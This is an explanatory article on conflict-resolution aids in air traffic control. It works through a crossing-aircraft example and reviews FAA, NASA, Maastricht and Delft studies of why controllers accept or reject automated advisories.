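# Controller acceptance and certification of automated conflict-resolution aids in air traffic control

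## What is a conflict-resolution aid, and who has to approve it?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and keep traffic moving. They watch aircraft on a screen, judge which will come too close to each other, and tell pilots by radio to climb, turn or change speed. A conflict-resolution aid is software that helps a controller choose these instructions. Its solver computes an instruction that would keep two aircraft apart, and its display shows that instruction as an advisory, which the controller can accept or reject. Engineers have worked on automating this decision for more than fifty years. No system in operation makes it for the controller, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Several of these researchers work at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control.

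### How controllers keep aircraft apart

An air navigation service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic control in a region, divides the airspace into sectors, which are blocks with boundaries on the map and often a floor or a ceiling. Two controllers normally run each sector that handles cruising flights, according to *The Area Controller* in SKYbrary, an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety. The tactical controller, also called the executive, talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions to fly a given level, heading or speed. The planner works mostly by telephone, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each flight will cross the boundary, and looks for problems early. The two usually have equal authority. They also check each other's work, although SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* notes that this checking is not formally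 part of either job.

Separation minima set how close two aircraft may come to each other. *Time of Closest Approach in Three-Dimensional Airspace*, a NASA memorandum (Muñoz and Narkawicz, 2010), gives the typical minima as 5 nautical miles (NM, about 9 km) horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and aircraft need to meet only one of them. Two aircraft lose separation when they meet neither. A conflict is a prediction, which can be wrong, that they will lose separation within some look-ahead time if nobody acts. The minima vary with airspace and surveillance. In the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both runs and regulates air traffic control, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* prescribes 5 miles for most en-route airspace but allows 3 in designated areas with good surveillance.

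Controllers work in a repeating cycle. They scan the screen, giving each aircraft a second or two and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. To find conflicts, they first pick out aircraft at the same level, then discard the pairs that plainly will not meet, then measure the rest. If the measurement shows a conflict, they choose a resolution, issue it by radio, and monitor the aircraft until the danger has passed.

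SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* describes detection as arguably the most complex part of the controller's job, and resolution as relatively straightforward once the controller has found the problem. If that is right, a resolution aid helps with the part controllers find easier, which is a disadvantage for a new product. But a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another with a third aircraft, and this becomes more likely as traffic increases.

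### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 NM a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. Aircraft A is 80 NM from the crossing point and aircraft B is 84 NM from it. Will they pass safely?

Put the crossing point at the origin, with A coming from the west and B from the south. What matters is the position of A relative to B, written **s**, and the velocity of A relative to B, written **v**:

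$$\mathbf{s} = (-80,\ 84)\ \text{NM}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = (8,\ -8)\ \text{NM per minute}.$$

If both hold their course and speed, the distance between them after $t$ minutes is $|\mathbf{s} + t\mathbf{v}|$. The square of that distance is a quadratic in $t$, so it has a single lowest point, which Muñoz and Narkawicz locate at

$$t^{*} = -\frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^{2}} = \frac{1312}{128} = 10.25\ \text{minutes}.$$

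At that moment $\mathbf{s} + t^{*}\mathbf{v} = (2,\ 2)$, with A 2 NM past the crossing point and B 2 NM short of it. The distance between them is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 NM, which is less than 5 NM, so the pair is in conflict. A rule of thumb from SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives the same answer. When A reaches the crossing point, B is 4 NM away, and at a right-angle crossing the gap then shrinks by about 30 per cent.

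If these predictions are correct, nobody would be hurt, because the aircraft would be within 5 NM of each other for only about 44 seconds and never closer than 5 km. But the predictions are uncertain. If B flies 24 knots faster than predicted, both aircraft reach the crossing point at the same instant. If B flies 18 knots slower, they pass just over 5 NM apart, so there is no conflict. Winds aloft can easily change ground speeds by that much, and they affect aircraft on different tracks differently.

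(The flat formula is enough because both aircraft are level. With climbs and descents, straight-line distance misleads, since the zone to protect is a cylinder some thirty times wider than it is high. Muñoz and Narkawicz instead divide the sideways distance by 5 NM and the vertical distance by 1,000 feet and take the larger result. A value below 1 is a loss of separation.)

### How far ahead the aid works

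Control rooms and cockpits already have several tools that warn of converging aircraft, and they differ mainly in how early they warn. The ground-based figures below come from SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, and the cockpit figure comes from *ACAS Safety Letter NOV* (2022).

| Tool | Look-ahead time | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-term conflict detection | up to 20–30 minutes | Planning: the controller prepares a solution in advance |
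| Tactical controller tool | 5–8 minutes | Checking a clearance and correcting it if necessary |
| Short-term conflict alert | 1–2 minutes | Warning the controller that a breach is imminent |
| Airborne collision avoidance | 15–35 seconds before closest approach | Telling the pilots to climb or descend |

A conflict-resolution aid belongs in the upper half of this table. The crossing pair, ten minutes from closest approach, is a typical case because there is time to compare several solutions and for a pilot to carry one out. Two minutes before closest approach, the aircraft would still be 23 NM apart but closing at more than 11 NM a minute, and the controller would have little use for a list of solutions. SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* describes the equipment in the last row as a last resort that operates irrespective of separation standards. Its commands to pilots,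 who have only seconds to respond, are called "resolution advisories", a term also used for the suggestions a conflict-resolution aid gives a controller.

The boundary between detecting and advising is less clear than Carvell and colleagues imply. They say today's tools offer no suggestions about what to do, but SKYbrary reports that some versions of the tactical tool propose an action, such as a ten-degree right turn.

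### Separation that is predicted and separation that is ensured

SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* lists the usual solutions to a conflict, including a change of level, a change of speed, a turn off the route (vectoring) and a short cut to a later point on it. Any of these could resolve the crossing conflict, but each depends on different things going right afterwards.

Suppose the controller slows B by 18 knots. The formula now gives a closest approach of 5.04 NM, which would resolve the conflict. This is predicted separation, so it depends on the forecast being accurate. An error of 6 knots in B's speed would reduce it to 4.3 NM. Controllers therefore add a buffer to the minimum, and when they use a speed change they have to keep checking that the gap is opening.

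Now suppose the controller tells B to descend 1,000 feet. At an ordinary rate, that takes a minute or two. It would take five minutes even at 200 feet a minute, the slow rate that SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* (2025) uses as a warning about heavy aircraft in a climb, and the pair won't come within 5 NM for almost ten minutes. Once B is level, the two aircraft will pass 1,000 feet apart even if either is early or late, the wind changes or the radio fails. This is ensured separation, which holds without further instructions from the controller and even if the predictions prove somewhat wrong.

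NATS's basic course, as Carvell and colleagues describe it, teaches British trainees a method that achieves the separation minima and tries to guarantee them even if no further instruction follows. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) likewise expects controllers to allow for a loss of communication when issuing a clearance. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to software. Their agent, Mallard, simulates every candidate clearance under varied winds, slow pilot responses and fifteen minutes of lost communication, during which each aircraft continues on its last clearance. It keeps only the candidates that remain safe throughout. So far it has resolved conflicts only in simplified test scenarios.

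Moving B to another level ensures separation only from the traffic the controller has considered, and the new level may hold an aircraft the controller has overlooked. The move also burns extra fuel, because aircraft usually cruise at their most efficient level. Levels alternate by direction of flight, so a 1,000-foot change puts B at a level meant for oncoming traffic. B stays there for a few minutes if its radio works, but could stay much longer after a radio failure. A 2,000-foot change avoids this problem but burns more fuel.

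Controllers also do not always insist on the fail-safe option. In a SKYbrary example, the pilot of a flight at 32,000 feet wants to climb to 40,000 and will cross another aircraft at 36,000. The controller first clears the flight to 34,000, which is safe whatever happens. The controller clears it through the other aircraft's level only after seeing that it is climbing fast and asking the pilot to confirm that the rate will last. The second clearance relies on a prediction that the controller has just checked. A solver that went straight to that clearance might be correct about the outcome, but it would skip the step that made the controller comfortable.

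### From listing options to acting alone

In the European plan for modernising air traffic management, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap* grades software by how much of this work it leaves to the human. At level 1, the software displays all the feasible options and the controller decides. For the crossing pair, it might mark which levels and headings are free for B. At level 2, it proposes the option it calculates is best, say a descent of 1,000 feet, and the controller improves it or makes the final decision. At level 3, the controller chooses which aircraft to hand over to the software and can override it. At level 4, the software runs on its own under human supervision and suggests returning to a lower level of automation when it nears the limits of what it was designed to handle.

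A single product may span several levels of automation. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system planned for the Maastricht control centre that would show the conflict-free solutions, recommend the best one, and carry out solutions itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. SESAR's timetable, which is slow for software, schedules level 0 across Europe in 2030, level 2 by 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045.

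Strictly speaking, conflict-resolution aids belong to levels 1 and 2, where a person must approve each advisory before it reaches the aircraft. At level 3, the controller approves clearances as a group by choosing which flights to delegate, so an individual clearance may be issued without anyone having judged it first.

### Acceptance, trust and reliance

In research on controllers and their tools, "acceptance" can mean a controller's willingness to use an aid at all, or the share of its advisories that the controller takes. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project on what drives acceptance in air traffic control, reports acceptance in the second sense, as a count of solutions that controllers turned down.

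Trust is a controller's belief that the aid will do its job in the situation at hand, and reliance is acting on its output. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research across several industries, Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Both happen easily in a busy sector.

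The crossing pair shows how much acceptance, reliance and trust can differ. A controller who has already decided to send B down 1,000 feet sees the aid propose the same thing and clicks to accept. The acceptance rate goes up, but the controller has not relied on the aid. Another controller thinks highly of the solver but rejects the same advisory because a colleague in the sector below needs that level in five minutes. That rejection is not evidence of how much the controller trusts the aid. The percentage of accepted advisories therefore does not reliably measure trust or the solver's quality.

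Lee and See argue that people's trust in a machine should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the machine can do. Too little trust leads people to reject capable automation (disuse), and too much leads them to rely on it where they should not (misuse). Controllers seem to be practised at calibrating their trust in the tools they have. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield observed two British operations rooms and interviewed the staff. Controllers compared one tool with another when in doubt, told colleagues about the odd cases in which a tool needs checking, and followed their training never to decide based on a tool alone. However, those tools mostly provide facts and forecasts, and a second tool can often confirm a forecast. A recommendation is harder to check this way because several different answers may all be right.

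### Who has to say yes

Three parties can stop an aid from being used. The controller can ignore individual advisories or the whole aid. The service provider, which employs the controllers and is responsible for the service, can decline to buy the aid or switch it on. The regulator, such as the Civil Aviation Authority in Britain, can refuse permission. Each judges something different. A controller has seconds to decide whether a particular descent is safe for a particular aircraft. A provider weighs cost, training and capacity over years, and has to build the safety argument, the structured case that the changed service will be acceptably safe. The regulator examines that case and its supporting evidence.

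The last step, often called "certification", involves two separate decisions. Certifying equipment means confirming that a product meets the requirements set for it. Approving a change to a service means agreeing that a particular control centre, with its own sectors, surveillance, procedures and staff, may start working in a new way. Cockpit equipment is treated similarly: the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) covers how crews use such systems, while a separate document covers approval of the equipment as part of an aircraft's design. Different rules govern control rooms, but the distinction applies there too, so a provider that owns a certified solver may still lack permission to use it on live traffic.

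For the crossing pair, the equipment question is whether the solver, given correct positions and speeds, will always return a clearance that keeps A and B apart. The service question also covers the conditions in which controllers use the aid. The radar track may lag, the level below may belong to another sector whose controller is on the telephone, or the aid may fail at the busiest hour, after controllers have spent a year getting used to it. The regulator also oversees the controllers themselves. British controllers qualify for specific sectors and, as Procter and Rouncefield report, must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. An aid that made most of the decisions would raise the question of what those hours should consist of. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects both controller licensing and system certification to change before its higher levels of automation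 can work.

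## How well do automated solvers perform, and which are in use?

The record only partly supports a common account of conflict-resolution aids, that engineers have built solvers that work and controllers have rejected them. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) gives a similar explanation, that many algorithms exist but only a few have reached real operations because controllers' acceptance is limited. However, the best-documented early solver had no answer for more than half of the alerts in its largest test. With later solvers, researchers measured how controllers behaved more than how often the solver was right. One busy European centre has used an aid daily since 2024, although the controller still chooses the manoeuvre.

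### AERA and the missing resolver

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the FAA, built a solver for the American programme Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA). The solver, called Problem Analysis Resolution and Ranking, worked out several possible changes to a flight and proposed the best one.

According to *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), the solver became part of the prototype of a larger product, the User Request Evaluation Tool, in 1998, but the version the FAA later installed in all 20 of its en-route centres did not include it. That version gave controllers conflict detection and trial planning, in which they enter a proposed change and the software checks it for conflicts. If the change fails, they have to think of another themselves.

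The FAA adopted software that tests resolutions proposed by controllers, but not software that generates them. Hah and colleagues do not explain the decision or give figures for how well the solver worked. AERA is therefore poor evidence that controllers rejected a good solver, though people sometimes cite it that way.

### The Conflict Resolution Advisory tests of 1991 and 1992

The FAA was also testing a different solver, Conflict Resolution Advisory, which started much later in a conflict. It ran only after the short-term conflict alert went off, and showed one resolution, such as a 30-degree right turn, as a line of text in a list of alerts.

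*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) reports a 1991 trial in which six controllers from the Fort Worth centre used the prototype in busy simulated traffic. In the first week, three of them were free to use or ignore the advisories. Over 16 hours and about 300 alerts, they issued the displayed manoeuvre 16 times, or for about 5 per cent of alerts. They usually resolved the conflict first and read the advisory afterwards if they had time, and they said they sometimes used one just to see what it would do. In the second week, the researchers told the other three controllers to read each advisory aloud and judge it. They found 90 of 125 advisories acceptable, or 72 per cent. The acceptance rate for the same software thus depended on whether controllers were asked to judge the advisories.

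*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) reports a larger test, in which eight controllers worked for about 68 hours with an improved version of the solver. The controllers rated traffic at 111 per cent of normal on average. The alarm went off 1,411 times. In 53 per cent of those cases the solver offered no advisory, often because one aircraft was flying visually without a flight plan or because separation would be lost before the solver could compute an answer. Controllers accepted 193 (75 per cent) of the 258 advisories they judged. They rejected most of the others because they thought the turn was too small or would bring the aircraft into conflict with another nearby. The study did not test whether these safety objections were correct.

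Part of the solver's trouble came from the time people need to read. While a controller reads an advisory and a pilot responds, both aircraft keep flying, so the solver has to allow for the delay. Controllers took 18 seconds on average to approve an advisory in 1992, up from 13 the year before. Cardosi and colleagues put the upper limit for controller and pilot together at 49 seconds, in which time the crossing pair of the previous section would close by more than 9 NM. A longer allowance rules out more manoeuvres. After the 1991 test, the allowance in the software went up from 24 to 40 seconds, and the share of alerts for which controllers reported no resolution rose from 11 to 28 per cent. (More visual flights in the 1992 traffic also contributed.)

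Six of the eight controllers said afterwards that they would not use the aid as it stood because it was not reliable enough. Another would never use it, because reading the list meant looking away from the aircraft in conflict, and the last might use it occasionally as a back-up. Their judgment seems fair, since the solver offered no solution half the time. Hah and colleagues reported that twenty years later, American en-route controllers had software to detect conflicts but still resolved them themselves.

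### The same idea in 2013

Hah and colleagues tested MITRE's successor to the AERA solver. It had the same name as the 1992 aid but worked on a longer timescale, detecting conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and checking possible changes up to twelve. Clicking on an aircraft's level, heading or speed opened a menu with the solver's preferred resolution marked, and another menu ranked different kinds of resolution against each other.

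Twelve working controllers from centres other than Kansas City worked two of Kansas City's high-altitude sectors in pairs, each made up of a tactical controller and a planner. In each 50-minute run, traffic grew from about a third to 150 per cent of the sector's alert level, the aircraft count at which the FAA flags a possible overload. The pairs worked without the aid, with it on the planner's screen only, and with it on both screens.

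The scenario contained 22 conflicts that would have led to a loss of separation if nobody had acted. Without the aid, controllers first changed an aircraft's path 10.3 minutes after the previous sector offered it to them, compared with 7.7 minutes when the aid was on the planner's screen only and 8.3 minutes when it was on both screens. With the aid, they also resolved these conflicts about nine minutes before the expected loss of separation instead of six. The share of conflicts that became urgent, reaching a predicted gap of under 6 NM within six minutes, fell from 62 per cent to 24 or 23 per cent. Workload, flight time and distance flown stayed the same. Controllers caused four losses of separation without the aid, three with it on the planner's screen only and one with it on both screens, which is too few to show a difference.

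These are good results, but the solver's advice may not have produced them, and a better display of conflicts might have helped as much. Hah and colleagues had not yet analysed whether controllers opened the menus to use the solver's resolution, to look something up or to build their own.

The controllers' complaints were more specific than in 1992. The solver often recommended a level meant for traffic in the opposite direction, which is where a 1,000-foot descent would put aircraft B in the crossing pair. Controllers ignored such advisories and spent time looking for another level. Other advisories turned an aircraft in front of crossing traffic, where controllers prefer to turn it behind. Hah and colleagues grant that these turns may have been valid. These turns are the clearest cases in the FAA's tests of controllers refusing resolutions that would probably have kept the aircraft apart.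 Even so, seven of the twelve controllers wanted the aid on both screens, three wanted it for the planner only, and one saw no need for it. Hah and colleagues concluded that the aid could become acceptable in operation if MITRE removed the wrong-way levels, cut the number of clicks and showed less information.

### NASA's test of near-full automation

NASA's solver, the Auto-Resolver, could advise a controller or act alone. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) analyses a two-week simulation from 2012 that used it both ways. Seven FAA front-line managers, one of them recently retired, took the main roles, five as tactical controllers and two as supervisors. Retired controllers supported them. They ran five neighbouring high-altitude sectors of the Cleveland centre under four successive divisions of labour. Traffic rose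 at each stage, as did the share of aircraft with datalink, which carries clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of speech.

| Arrangement | Aircraft per sector (alert level) | Aircraft with datalink | Who works out the resolution | Conflicts resolved by level | Conflicts resolved by route or heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | None | Controller, warned by a conflict detector | 83% | 10% |
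| Minimum | 22 | 25% | Controller, who can test changes on screen | 82% | 7% |
| Moderate | 27 | 50% | Controller, who can ask the solver | 61% | 32% |
| Maximum | 36 | 100% | Solver within set limits, controller for exceptions | 19% | 75% |

In the moderate arrangement, a controller could request a new path from the Auto-Resolver, edit it and send it to the aircraft. A separate program suggested headings for conflicts less than three minutes away. In the maximum arrangement, the software detected conflicts, resolved most of them, handed flights off to the next sector and alerted the controller when it encountered a problem. The controller could block the software from handling a particular aircraft.

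The shift from level changes to route changes has several possible causes. Mercer and colleagues point out that a route change is laborious to read out by radio but easy to send by datalink, and that controllers in dense traffic may have wanted to keep aircraft at the right levels for their direction. Traffic, datalink and automation all increased together, so the simulation cannot separate their effects.

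Within the maximum arrangement, controllers still changed an aircraft's level in roughly a quarter or more of the common types of conflict, while the solver changed routes almost wherever it could. A controller can easily stop a climb until another aircraft has passed overhead and then let it continue, but a climb in steps is awkward to send by datalink. Controllers also tended to act soon after a conflict appeared, whereas the solver was set to wait until eight minutes before the predicted breach. A supervising controller may therefore be unable to tell whether the solver is waiting or has missed the conflict.

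Mercer and colleagues do not give a success rate for the solver. Their 1,076 conflicts include those that people or software resolved and those that ended in a loss of separation, but exclude detected conflicts that nobody acted on, most of which were probably false alarms. The simulation showed that people and software could share the work in this way at twice the normal traffic level, but the analysis does not show how safely. If Carvell and colleagues are right that no operational system makes these decisions for the controller, no centre uses the maximum arrangement today.

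### What Maastricht uses and what it is building

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre handles up to 5,500 flights a day in the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. Its software used to warn controllers of conflicts without suggesting solutions. In March 2024, the centre introduced the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, which its engineers developed from research at Delft (TU Delft, 2024).

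The display shows a controller which actions are safe. It is based on the solution space, an idea Zou and colleagues explain. Around the selected aircraft, the software draws the headings and speeds the aircraft could fly and marks those that would lead to a conflict.

The crossing pair shows what this involves. Aircraft A and B start 116 NM apart. They will pass within 5 NM of each other if A's motion relative to B points within

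$$\arcsin\frac{5}{116} \approx 2.5^{\circ}$$

of the straight line between them, and at present it is 1.4 degrees off that line. As both fly at the same speed, each degree that B turns swings the relative motion by half a degree. If B turns now and A carries on, every heading from about 2 degrees left to about 8 degrees right of B's present one leads to a conflict. On a display of this kind those headings would appear as a blocked wedge. The controller can see at a glance that 3 degrees left is enough to take B behind A, and that going in front takes a turn of at least 8 degrees. Each further aircraft nearby may add a wedge of its own, and the controller picks a heading from what remains.

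It is hard to say how much the display has helped. TU Delft credits it with faster and more intuitive decisions but reports no measurements. Zou and colleagues, including Clark Borst, a founder of the approach, say that such interfaces are broadly accepted. They also concede that solution-space displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often miss the best solution.

The display marks all the safe headings and recommends none of them, which puts it at level 1 of SESAR's scale. Carvell and colleagues state that operational tools suggest no actions. Apart from the tactical tools that propose a turn, whether that is true depends on whether "suggest" means recommending one clearance or also includes showing the controller what would work. The display does much of a solver's computing, and controllers use it every day.

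ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, also chooses a solution. Hendrickx lists its rules in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*. It must keep traffic free of conflicts and inside the sector, and its solutions must be stable. It tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, let it climb as early and descend as late as possible, and sequence flights at the exit. After sending a clearance, it compares the instruction with the data the aircraft sends back.

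ARGOS requires 5 NM between aircraft now, 6 NM one minute ahead and 8 NM eight minutes ahead. The growing margin makes sense because predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. If the 8 NM figure applied to the crossing pair, slowing B by 18 knots would no longer be enough, since that gives only 5.04 NM, and the blocked headings would run from about 5 degrees left to 11 degrees right. The margin also means that the solver will move some aircraft that would have passed safely. Undated slides from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre give smaller figures for an early version, 5.5 NM at one minute and 6.5 NM at eight, so the developers have since doubled the distance added to the basic 5 NM.

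The early version of ARGOS was meant for the quiet hours between one and three in the morning. Hendrickx describes the larger aim of fully automating separation in simple traffic and supporting controllers in the rest. The latest, modest sign of progress is EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders, closed on 22 June, for a programmer to work on the ARGOS interface. This suggests that the system is still in development.

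Other solvers are at the trial stage. Unmanned Airspace describes a SESAR trial in which eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked with three kinds of support: conflict detection alone, advisories learned from real controllers' decisions, and advisories that followed expert judgement. SESAR said it was too early to give results. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that Project Bluebird's agents in Britain have taken simulator exams modelled on those for trainee controllers.

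### SMART manages traffic flow

In 2026, the FAA put an AI system called SMART into service across the United States to help manage traffic demand. It does not resolve conflicts, so controllers are still responsible for keeping two aircraft 5 NM apart. SMART uses about 200 data streams to recommend how to manage the airspace and schedule flights, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Its users are traffic managers, who try to keep demand within what the airspace can handle. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, explains that it helps them anticipate congestion and bad weather. Airways' *FAA's SMART Rollout Targets Congestion Before Aircraft Leave the Gate* describes a system for rebalancing schedules before flights push back.

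The FAA started using SMART over the Washington area on 21 September. Lawmakers asked for a pause there (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*), with concerns about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). By 11 November the FAA was still extending the system to all 22 en-route centres. Critics told Rose (2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*) that the $875 million effort would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

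The early results are small. SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by mid-November, or three or four a day, saving each about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). It went from first use to national expansion in seven weeks, which is quick for this field. But a bad recommendation from SMART should only waste time and fuel, because controllers still separate the aircraft, so its quick approval is weak evidence of how a solver that issues clearances would fare.

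### What simulated performance leaves out

Simulated conflicts usually have fewer complications than real ones. The 1991 solver had no data on thunderstorms or restricted airspace and could turn an aircraft into either. Only one of the six scenarios in the FAA's early tests included significant weather, and none of the 2013 scenarios did. A solver that lacked weather data could therefore have scored well in 2013, and controllers would have discovered the problem the first time they used it in a storm.

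The simulation can also cause losses of separation. Of the twelve in 2013, people playing the pilots caused two, an unrealistic simulated climb rate caused one, and either a simulated pilot or the software that flew the aircraft may have caused another. Counting all twelve against the controllers and their aid would overstate their total by up to half.

Short tests also miss the effects of habit. Controllers tested in 2013 said they needed at least a week of training, and over three days their workload ratings fell faster with the aid than without it, so a longer trial might have favoured the aid. But experience could also do harm. Cardosi and colleagues expected controllers to stop hesitating over advisories from a system that had always been right, and warned that the outcome would then depend on the solver alone. Their scenarios produced about 20 alerts an hour, which kept controllers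 far more watchful for conflicts than a quiet night shift would.

Rare failures are hard to find in a simulation. Even if all 1,076 of NASA's simulated conflicts had been independent of each other and ended safely, a standard statistical rule would give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was no higher than 3 in 1,076, or about 1 in 360. At that rate, a centre that resolved 100 conflicts a day would have a failure every three or four days.

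## Why do controllers reject resolutions that would have worked?

Suppose an aid advises turning aircraft B of the crossing pair 3 degrees left to pass behind A, and the controller rejects the advisory. If the controller thinks 3 degrees is too small a turn, the rejection is mistaken, because that turn would be enough. If the controller agrees that the turn would work but would rather move A, the rejection is a matter of preference. If B's pilot has just reported a storm to the left and the aid's solver has no weather data, the rejection is well founded.

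An acceptance rate does not distinguish between these rejections, though they call for different remedies. A clearer display might prevent the mistake, but it would not help when the solver has no data on the storm. The FAA's tests could not distinguish them either, because the solvers themselves had faults.

### An aid without a solver

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst wanted to know whether controllers would accept an aid that solved conflicts exactly as they did. An earlier European project had tried to build a solver around controllers' own rules of thumb, but such a solver may still disagree with any particular controller. In MUFASA, another European research project, the researchers avoided this problem by testing an aid that had no solver. Westin's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the fullest account of the experiment.

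Strategic conformance is Westin's term for the match between how a solver resolves a conflict and how the individual controller would. A sound solver can easily lack it. For the crossing pair, the smallest turn is 3 degrees left for B. Under the international right-of-way rules, A would give way because B is on its right, and it would have to turn about 8 degrees right to pass behind B. Controllers often ignore those rules and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, because that leaves them less to monitor. Others turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour. All of these solutions work, and the best one depends on how much weight the controller gives to distance, monitoring and fairness.

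The experiment took four weeks.

1. In the first week, 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland each worked 16 two-minute traffic scenarios without advice. The researchers had made these from four originals by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints. Each scenario contained one planted conflict, with other traffic around it as a distraction.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers sorted the recorded solutions by which aircraft the controller had moved, whether by heading, speed or both, and in which direction.
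3. In the last week, the same controllers worked the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which was different but also worked.
4. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. After each scenario, they rated how far they agreed with the advisory on a scale from 1 to 100.

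The advisories appeared on a solution-space display like the one Maastricht now uses. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

### How the controllers responded

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Busy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
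| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in response time between busy and light traffic, which narrowly misses the usual threshold.

Controllers clearly preferred their own solutions, but they still rejected 64 of 256, or a quarter, which is the experiment's best-known result. (TU Delft's project page, *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, gives 61 rejections, which makes little difference.) They rejected 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions. If the best match a solver could achieve is to replay a controller's own solution, a perfect match would prevent fewer than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions.

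The results count against the idea that controllers simply refuse advice from machines. Controllers who did that would reject both kinds of advisory equally, and probably quickly. These controllers told the two kinds apart, and they took longer to reject an advisory (6.9 seconds) than to accept one (4.7 seconds). This comparison would not reveal a milder bias that lowered acceptance of all the advisories by the same amount.

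Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as whose solution was shown. Acceptance was higher in busy scenarios, but Hilburn, Westin and Borst suspect that controllers did not fully evaluate the advisories there, in which case the higher rate is not a good sign. The agreement ratings offer weak support for this. Controllers disagreed most with their colleagues' solutions in light traffic, when they had more time to judge them, and were close to neutral about them in busy traffic, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

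The MUFASA researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Controllers who believed this had no reason to reject an advisory as unsafe. The scenarios also had no wind, weather or neighbouring sectors to negotiate with, so the controllers knew almost nothing beyond what was on the screen. These conditions rule out most mistaken rejections and nearly all those based on information a solver lacks. The remaining rejections were mostly a matter of taste, along with cases where the controller had found a more efficient solution. MUFASA is therefore good evidence that controllers reject safe advice because they would have done something else. It cannot show how often this happens in a real control room, where the other reasons for rejection also apply.

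The preferences the study measured may also have been less settled than usual. All the aircraft had to stay at one level, so controllers could not use level changes, which NASA's controllers had used for most conflicts when they worked out the resolutions themselves. Most of the Shannon controllers were fairly new, with 2.5 years' experience on average, and the display was new to them all. Several said the display had opened up a new way of working by making speed changes easier to use. Controllers who rejected solutions recorded three weeks earlier may have done so because they had since learned better ones.

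### Why reject one's own solution?

The researchers offered three explanations for the rejected quarter of solutions. Controllers might be inconsistent and no longer prefer the solution they chose a month earlier. They might distrust advice because it comes from a machine, which the researchers call source bias. Or the display might not have shown clearly enough why the proposed solution made sense.

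Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). They used the same record-and-replay method but ran the simulator at twice real speed instead of four times. The planted conflict was a symmetrical version of the crossing pair, with two aircraft flying at right angles, at the same level and speed, and due to reach the crossing point at the same instant. Because neither aircraft was ahead, the geometry did not favour any one solution.

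Each controller solved this conflict four times without advice, with other scenarios in between to hide the repetition. Only three of the 14 consistently turned the same aircraft in the same direction. But 11 were consistent about where the aircraft they moved first would pass, with seven putting it behind the other aircraft and four putting it in front. Controllers thus had different habits, but these did not determine the details of the clearance.

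This matters because MUFASA had matched solutions by their details. With the crossing pair, a controller who likes to turn one aircraft behind the other might turn B 3 degrees left one week and A 8 degrees right three weeks later. An aid that replayed the first solution might well be rejected, even though the controller's habit had not changed. Asking controllers about their habits would not have solved the problem. Seven of the 14 consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, but none of those seven named that as their preferred solution in the questionnaire, and four named the reverse.

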